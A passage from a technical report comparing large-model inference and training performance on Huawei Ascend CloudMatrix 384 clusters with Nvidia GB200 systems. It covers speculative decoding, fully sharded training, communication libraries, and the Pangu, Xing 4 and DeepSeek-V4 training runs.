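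Both decode figures also depend on an assumed success rate for guessed tokens. DeepSeek-R1 can predict one extra token at each step and check it during the next. If the check succeeds, the step has produced two tokens. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of guesses succeed, for an average of 1.7 tokens per step. Checking the guesses made each layer about 44% slower at the batch size they used, so the technique increases throughput only if more than about 44% succeed. SGLang's result assumes the same 70%, so the assumption affects the comparison with SGLang less than it affects the absolute figures.

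The xDeepServe team later reported a higher decode rate of 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at about 50 milliseconds per token, in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*. The test used prompts and answers of 2,000 tokens each, and about 90% of guesses succeeded. At a 70% success rate, the same step time would give about 2,150 tokens per second per chip. Zuo and colleagues had already reached 2,360 with prompts of similar length but much shorter answers. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the workload and the better guesses.

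The xDeepServe tests also showed that spreading experts so widely causes delays, because every die has to wait for the slowest. Dispatch averaged 234 microseconds but took up to 1,231, and combine averaged 312 but took up to 2,939. In a more realistic workload, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens, the system began answering after 0.9 seconds and then took 34.8 milliseconds per token. The team gave no throughput for that workload.

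The lack of FP8 support seems to have done little harm to answer quality. Zuo and colleagues converted the model to INT8 and compared it with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. The scores were close. For example, the INT8 version scored 90.82 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 91.05 for the official service, and 78.96 on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, against 78.12.

Customers may not get the same speeds, because both Huawei teams wrote much of their software for this machine. Users of vLLM, another open-source serving program, need the vLLM-Ascend plug-in. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving on Ascend, describes the plug-in as a separate codebase that replaces substantial parts of vLLM and offers only some of the features vLLM has on Nvidia hardware, depending on the version.

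### How fully sharded training works

Ordinary data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every chip, together with its gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter, and the optimizer's running records. For a large model, no single chip has enough memory for all of this. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also gives each chip different training examples, but cuts the model into slices and stores one slice per chip. A training step then goes as follows:

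1. Before a layer runs, the chips exchange their slices of it, so that each briefly has the layer's full weights.
2. Each chip runs the layer on its own examples and deletes everything except its own slice.
3. After the last layer, the chips work backwards, gathering each layer again to compute its gradients.
4. They add up the gradients in such a way that each chip receives only the total for its own slice, and then release the layer.
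5. Each chip updates its slice of the parameters.

Chips can fetch the next layer while they compute the current one, which hides some of the communication. But the method still moves every layer's weights twice per pass through the model, and that traffic becomes a problem when the slices are in different supernodes. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the bandwidth between supernodes at roughly a tenth of the bandwidth inside one.

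Hybrid sharding keeps a complete set of model slices in each supernode, so all the gathering happens on the fast network and only gradients cross the slow one. Before the gradients cross, each die holds its supernode's total for only its own slice. If two supernodes each divide a model among 768 dies, each die exchanges only 1/768 of the gradients with its counterpart. The drawback is that the second supernode has to store another copy of the model.

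Sun and colleagues, from Huawei and Zhejiang University, adapted the communication to these two networks. PyTorch's version, FSDP2, copies several parameters into one buffer, sends them as a single message and copies them out again. Sending fewer messages saves time on Ethernet, but inside a supernode the copying can take more time than it saves. HyperParallel-FSDP therefore sends each parameter separately, straight to its final location. Between supernodes, it bundles the gradients into larger messages and sends them in the background until the chips have finished working backwards through the model.

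### HyperParallel-FSDP's results

Sun and colleagues compared complete training systems on Ascend hardware, using one software process, or rank, per die.

| Model | Dies | Baseline | Seconds per step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model | 16 | PyTorch FSDP2 | 3.72 → 2.61 | 29.7% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model without experts | 128 | Megatron | 6.19 → 4.61 | 25.5% |
| A 505-billion-parameter MoE model | 768 | None | 7.47 | – |

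A detailed recording of one step in the 16-die test helps explain how HyperParallel-FSDP saved 1,128 milliseconds over PyTorch. HyperParallel-FSDP spent 661 milliseconds less waiting for communication, and PyTorch spent another 451 milliseconds on packing and unpacking. Together these roughly match the total saving. However, HyperParallel-FSDP fetched one layer ahead and the PyTorch baseline did not, so some of the reduced waiting may come from that setting.

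The 128-die test compared HyperParallel-FSDP with a baseline of Megatron, Nvidia's training framework, running on Ascend chips. HyperParallel-FSDP raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak compute used for the model's own calculations, from 35.7% to 48.0%. These figures assume a peak of about 706 TFLOPS per chip. With the 780 TFLOPS listed in the April 2025 specifications, 48.0% would be about 43%. Each system ran once, for 1,000 steps, and their training losses stayed nearly identical, which is good evidence that the extra speed did not come from skipping necessary work.

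The 505-billion-parameter model trained at 421,000 tokens per second on 384 chips. Sun and colleagues, who describe the run as a demonstration of scale, measured 21 steps. MFU was only 19.1%. Sending tokens to experts took 19.5% of the time and the optimizer's communication took 7.8%, while communication for sharding, previously the problem, took only 2.9%. The chips also recomputed many intermediate results to save memory, which is extra arithmetic that MFU normally doesn't count.

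At this speed the system would process about 36 billion tokens a day, so ten trillion would take about 275 days. Anyone training a model on that many tokens would want several supernodes. But each of the three test jobs fit in one, so they provide little evidence about the part of the design that deals with the slow network.

Some of the optimizer traffic comes from Muon, which is increasingly popular but needs whole matrices, so it works poorly with sharding. Sun and colleagues built a distributed version that, on 16 NPUs, cut step time by 5% to 16% compared with three alternatives. They recorded one step for each comparison.

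HyperParallel-FSDP is part of the MindSpore project, but all of these results come from its PyTorch version, so they don't measure MindSpore's performance. The core sharding code also runs under MindSpore, while the automatic planner and distributed Muon do not.

### Communication inside the supernode

Faster communication libraries can also reduce waiting. Hu and colleagues built StrataCL to replace HCCL. It achieved up to 1.6 times the bandwidth of existing libraries in exchanges among groups of chips, and up to 1.4 times in expert dispatch and combine. For very large transfers, it was about 6% slower than a version of HCCL that also avoids intermediate copies.

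StrataCL saves time by preparing memory for remote access as soon as a program allocates it, before any transfer needs it. It also divides the work among a die's cores according to each destination's distance. Hu and colleagues found that reaching 95% of peak bandwidth took 24 of a die's 48 vector cores, leaving them unavailable for the model. For jobs that compute and communicate at once, StrataCL can hand the copying to a separate engine. Transfers are then 9% slower but occupy the cores for less than a twentieth of the time.

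In a training run of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 512 dies, StrataCL made each step up to 1.4 times as fast as with HCCL, Huawei's standard library. When serving the smaller DeepSeek-V4 Flash, it increased throughput by a factor of 1.9. Gains this large suggest that HCCL left much of the network's capacity unused. The early memory preparation also helps on Nvidia hardware, where a prototype on an eight-GPU B200 server raised serving throughput to 1.3 times that of Nvidia's standard library.

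### Comparing the results with the GB200 NVL72

None of these tests includes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which Huawei presents as its rival's best machine. Zuo and colleagues could hardly have used a GB200 baseline, because SGLang's early results appeared only that same month. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported decoding at 7,583 tokens per second per GPU for 2,000-token prompts. By September, LMSYS had reported 9,087 with the experts in FP8 and 13,386 with them in a 4-bit format. A team from Meta and Nvidia, writing for vLLM (2026), measured 10,100 with 2,000-token prompts and answers.

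Multiplying by the number of chips gives a rough comparison of whole systems. The last column uses the April 2025 figures for each system's power consumption.

| System and software | Decode tokens/s per chip | Whole system | Tokens/s per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, xDeepServe | 2,400 | 922,000 | 1,650 |
| GB200 NVL72, SGLang, June 2025 | 7,583 | 546,000 | 3,770 |
| GB200 NVL72, SGLang, FP8 experts | 9,087 | 654,000 | 4,510 |
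| GB200 NVL72, SGLang, 4-bit experts | 13,386 | 964,000 | 6,650 |
| GB200 NVL72, vLLM | 10,100 | 727,000 | 5,020 |

On these figures, one CloudMatrix 384 generates between 0.96 and 1.7 times as many tokens as one NVL72, but Nvidia's system generates 2.3 to 4 times as many per kilowatt. In prefill, Huawei's measured 5,655 tokens per second per chip comes to 2.2 million per second for the system, compared with 1.9 million for the NVL72 at SGLang's best rate. Huawei used prompts twice as long.

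The estimate could be well off because the teams did not use a common limit for the time per token, and the vLLM team used only eight GB200s for decode, so its result might not hold across a full rack. If only 70% of guessed tokens had been accepted on CloudMatrix 384, its total would drop to about 824,000. Even so, the serving tests support the idea that Huawei can match an Nvidia rack by using many more chips, but not that it does so as efficiently. None of the tests measured electricity use or the cost per token.

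The training results do not allow even a rough comparison with Nvidia, because they measure improvements over earlier software on Ascend chips. Software for Nvidia chips is also improving. SGLang's best decode rate on the GB200 rose by 77% between June and September 2025, partly because of the switch to 4-bit experts.

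## Large models trained on Ascend clusters

Huawei was training large language models on Ascend chips years before CloudMatrix 384. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) describes a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters, trained with MindSpore on 2,048 of the original Ascend 910 chips. MindSpore divided the model among the chips automatically. PanGu-α used all its parameters for every token, whereas Huawei's later large models are mixtures of experts, which need less arithmetic per token but much more communication.

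### Pangu Ultra MoE

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang, Yin et al., 2025) describes a Huawei model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. The team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs and chose its architecture to suit that hardware.

Training even a few candidate models of this size would have cost too much, so the team simulated about 10,000 designs. For each combination of layer count, layer width and number of experts, the simulator tried different ways of splitting the work among chips. It estimated the time for calculations, memory access and communication, accounted for any overlap among them, and predicted the length of a training step. For the final model, it predicted 15.49 seconds per step, but the actual time was 17.20 seconds. This 10% error matters little for ranking designs if it affects them all about equally.

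The selected design had 61 layers. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66. It also had the widest layers of the final candidates, which suits Ascend chips because they have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and network bandwidth. Wider layers mean larger matrix multiplications, so the chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches. The team also kept matrix dimensions to multiples of 256 so that, after being split among chips, they would still divide evenly into the 16 × 16 blocks that the cube cores multiply.

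Tang and colleagues raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 18.9% on about 4,000 NPUs to 30.0% on about 6,000. The last column is calculated from the cumulative gains they list.

| Change, in order | Cumulative gain in MFU | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Saving memory by recomputing or swapping out selected data | 15.8% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 28.6% | 11% |
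| Reducing delays caused by the CPUs | 49.2% | 16% |
| Merging small operators | 58.7% | 6% |

The memory savings come from keeping fewer intermediate results on the chip, which normally stores them until it calculates gradients. The usual method is to discard a whole layer's results and recompute them later. The team recomputed only results that took little computation to reproduce and moved some others to CPU memory.

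To reduce communication delays, the team had chips first exchange tokens between servers in bulk, then send them to the right experts over the faster links inside each server. Each chip also computed one part of a batch while tokens for another part were in transit. As a result, 95% of the communication overlapped with computation.

The software also uses recent steps to predict which experts will be busy, and moves experts between chips to balance the load. This raised MFU by a relative 10%, though the list of gains doesn't show it separately.

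Total throughput rose 2.4-fold, from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second, but the second cluster was 1.5 times as large. Throughput per NPU rose 1.6-fold, from about 153 to 243 tokens per second, which matches the increase in MFU.

DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, allows a rough comparison with Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek reported that training took 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU, which is 6.3 times the Pangu rate. Most of the gap comes from the chips. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Huawei model for images and text, lists the H800 at 989 TFLOPS in BF16 and two versions of the older Ascend 910B at 376 and 400. This difference accounts for a factor of about 2.5. DeepSeek also trained largely in FP8, which can account for up to another factor of two.

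The comparison uses the 910B because Tang and colleagues simulated that chip. They don't name the chip they trained on, but it was probably also the 910B, since the simulated step time was within 10% of the real one. The method for sending tokens to experts is also designed for ordinary servers with slow links between them. The run is therefore evidence that Huawei could train a very large model on Ascend chips, but it provides little information about CloudMatrix 384.

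It also says nothing about MindSpore. The team used Megatron with MindSpeed, Huawei's library for running it on Ascend. Both work with PyTorch.

The finished model was competitive for its time. In Huawei's tests, it scored 81.3% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 65.9%.

### Xing 4 and the idle time in pipelines

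The best evidence that MindSpore can train large models on the 910C comes from a customer, China Telecom. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the pretraining of a model in the Xing 4 family with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The lab used MindSpore HyperParallel on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. If each card is a complete two-die package, the cards would fill about 21 CloudMatrix 384 systems, and their combined peak BF16 performance would match that of about 6,500 Nvidia H100s, about 40% as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

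The lab's main change was to stop using pipeline parallelism, which divides the layers into stages on different chips. This saves memory but leaves chips idle at the start and end of every step.

Suppose there are four stages, and each batch is cut into eight micro-batches that take one unit of time per stage. The fourth stage can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through the other three, so it waits for three units. The first stage finishes its eighth micro-batch three units before the last stage does. The batch takes 11 units and each stage works for eight of them, so each stage is idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%. In general, with *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle share is (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1).

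Increasing the number of micro-batches to 32 would reduce the waste to 9%. But the lab was training on sequences of 262,144 tokens, with only 16 sequences in a batch, which limited how many micro-batches it could use.

HyperParallel's hybrid sharding saves enough memory for the lab to do without pipeline stages. The lab measured the effect on 1,024 NPUs.

| Configuration | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
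| Four pipeline stages | 36.4 |
| Four pipeline stages, interleaved | 34.2 |
| Hybrid sharding, no pipeline stages | 31.8 |
| The same, with less duplicated work in the Muon optimizer | 28.9 |
| The same, with selective recomputation | 26.9 |
| As for 28.9 seconds, with earlier gradients for sparse attention | 24.5 |

Removing the stages shortened each step by 12.6%, raising throughput by 14.5%. The abstract gives the gain as 16.1%, and the report doesn't explain why this differs from the table. Hybrid sharding raised throughput by only 7.5% over a better pipeline that used interleaving, which gives each group of chips two smaller, separate sets of layers so that work reaches the last group sooner.

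If 27% of the original 36.4-second step was idle time, removing it should have cut the step to about 26.5 seconds. The lab achieved less than half of that reduction, probably because sharding requires gathering and combining parameters, which offset much of the rest.

Still, this test covers training across supernodes, whereas Sun and colleagues' HyperParallel-FSDP jobs each fit inside one. A CloudMatrix 384 has 768 dies, so a job on 1,024 NPUs must span at least two systems, even if the lab counts each die as an NPU. Some gradients therefore had to cross the slower network between supernodes, and hybrid sharding was still faster than the pipelines.

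The lab next removed duplicate work from the Muon optimizer. Every chip holding part of a matrix had been assembling the full matrix and repeating the same calculation. The lab instead assigned each matrix to one chip, which did the calculation once and sent the results to the others. This cut step time by 9.1%.

The largest single gain, 15.2%, came from a change to the model's sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the earlier tokens that each new token attends to. The indexer has its own training objective, and the lab calculated its gradients layer by layer during the forward pass, so chips no longer had to store the data for them until the end of the step. The lab measured this change and selective recomputation separately, each against a baseline of 28.9 seconds. The two gains may overlap, because calculating the gradients early also removes the need to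 recompute the indexer.

At 24.5 seconds per step, the 1,024 NPUs process about 171,000 tokens per second. This speed isn't directly comparable to Pangu's, because attention over very long texts requires much more computation per token.

Like Huawei's Pangu team, the lab found that wide, shallow models run more efficiently on Ascend chips. Its 45-layer design, which had larger experts and used more of them per token, trained about 10% faster than its 60-layer one. Each extra layer adds routing, normalisation and other small operations that leave the cube cores idle.

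### Running 8,192 cards together

The step times above come from the smaller cluster. *TeleChat to Xing4* gives only one performance result at full scale, and it concerns the ordinary CPUs.

CPUs load the training data and send instructions to the NPUs. If the operating system interrupts a thread doing this work, an NPU gets its instructions late, and every chip that needs that NPU's results has to wait. The lab restricted training threads to particular CPU cores and moved system services, logging and many hardware interrupts to other cores. Throughput rose by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192.

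The difference makes sense because a synchronised step can't finish until its slowest card does. If each card had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay in a given step, at least one delay would occur in about 40% of steps on 512 cards and in almost every step on 8,192. The lab had planned six configurations to separate the effects of assigning cores and moving other work away, but it reports only the combined gain. Pangu's 16% gain from CPU improvements suggests that the problem isn't specific to MindSpore.

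The Xing 4 report shows that the lab ran a very large training job on 910Cs, but it gives no MFU, number of training tokens or quality scores for the 285-billion-parameter model. The lab has released the weights of a smaller, 29-billion-parameter Xing 4 model, also trained entirely on Ascend with MindSpore, and says it is now training models with a trillion parameters.

Neither the Xing 4 nor the Pangu report gives a failure rate, a total cost or the energy used. Failure rates matter because one broken chip can stop a whole job, which then has to restart from its last saved state. Meta reported that Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. Without similar figures for Ascend, outsiders can't calculate how much of its measured speed a cluster can sustain over a run lasting months.

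### DeepSeek's failed run and the cost of leaving CUDA

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run on Ascend chips for R2, the planned successor to its R1 model. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training but kept working with Huawei on running the model on Ascend. The sources said the problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May.

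Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections and worse software. The article didn't establish which of these problems stopped DeepSeek. The account is still plausible, and fits Xu's acknowledgement the following month that customers had raised many issues with Ascend. DeepSeek's next major model family, V4, came out in 2026.

Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra MoE by the time of the Financial Times report, so the hardware could support a large run. But the Pangu team were Huawei engineers who could adapt both the model and the software, while DeepSeek's engineers had built their training system around Nvidia's chips.

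Chen and colleagues at Huawei say common CUDA-based frameworks can't use Ascend hardware directly, and that simple adaptations bring "high costs and performance losses". CANN covers the core functions but lacks many less common operators, third-party tools and community resources. This complaint is stronger evidence coming from Huawei than it would be from a competitor. Chen and colleagues don't say how much money or working time a move to Ascend takes.

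The training framework MindSpeed-MLLM combines parts of several existing Huawei libraries, none of which did everything its developers needed. The library for multimodal models lacked robust support for loading data across many machines and for resuming interrupted training. Convolutions, a standard operation in image processing, ran slowly in CANN 8.0, so the developers rewrote them as matrix multiplications. To check that the new software trained models correctly, they compared it with the open-source framework Llama-Factory. Models trained with the two frameworks scored within 1.5 points of each other on general benchmarks.

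The team used the framework to train a 671-billion-parameter multimodal model on Ascend, starting from DeepSeek-V3's trained weights. The training used 106 billion multimodal tokens, a small number compared with what pretraining such a model from scratch would require.

Some of the hardware problems that Chen and colleagues describe apply only to older machines. They list 64 GB/s for the links between 910B cards. Hu and colleagues measured more than twice that between 910Cs in different nodes, but faster links don't solve the problem of missing operators.

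### Training on CloudMatrix 384 without MindSpore

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows how much tuning a new model can need even on CloudMatrix 384. The team took finished DeepSeek-V4 models and trained them further, a step called post-training, to solve operations research problems such as scheduling and transport planning. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

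V4-Pro reached an MFU of only 11.67% with an open-source training recipe. Communication took up 52.2% of the recorded NPU time. The supernode's fast network seems to have worked well for expert parallelism, which accounted for just 14.5% of that communication time. Pipeline transfers took 36.7%, largely because stages were waiting for one another, and tensor and data parallelism took 48.4%.

The calculations were inefficient too. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. Many did little except copy data or convert it between number formats. The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17% of computing time, more than any other operation, while leaving the arithmetic units mostly idle.

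The team reduced tensor parallelism in the attention layers, interleaved the pipeline stages and moved optimizer data to CPU memory in the background. It merged chains of small operations into single kernels, making one of them almost nine times as fast. It also built an AI agent to rewrite difficult kernels. The agent sped up the backward pass of sparse attention by 21% to 24%. Together, these changes raised MFU to 34.22%, nearly three times its initial value.

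The training raised V4-Pro's average score on four operations-research benchmarks from 70.2% to 77.3%. In the published stability test, the team trained the smaller V4-Flash for 800 steps without a skipped step or numerical failure. The team reports using 128 NPUs, but the eight nodes it used hold 64 two-die packages, so it was evidently counting dies. At 8,192 tokens per sequence and 128 sequences per step, the run covered about 840 million tokens, far too few to predict how a cluster of thousands of chips would behave over months.

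For continued pretraining, the team used MindSpeed and TorchTitan-NPU, an Ascend version of a PyTorch training system. Its long-context recipe for V4-Flash, much like Xing 4's, used sharding without pipeline stages. Developers can therefore use this approach on CloudMatrix 384 without adopting MindSpore.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Training software | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 200 billion | 2,048 Ascend 910s | MindSpore | – |
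| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | About 6,000 NPUs, probably 910Bs | MindSpeed and Megatron | 30.0% |
| Xing 4 | 285 billion | 8,192 910Cs | MindSpore HyperParallel | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | 1.6 trillion | CloudMatrix 384 | MindSpeed and TorchTitan-NPU | 34.2% |

The two MFU figures come from different models and kinds of training, so they don't show which software is more efficient. None of these teams trained the same model on the same chips with both MindSpore and PyTorch.

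The choice of framework probably depends on the code a team already has. China Telecom had used MindSpore for earlier models and could build on that work. A team starting from a PyTorch model such as DeepSeek-V4 would have to rewrite it for MindSpore, and there is no published evidence that the result would run faster. China Telecom also uses software from the PyTorch ecosystem. For Xing 4's reinforcement learning, it uses SGLang to generate answers and Slime, an open-source training system, to coordinate the process.
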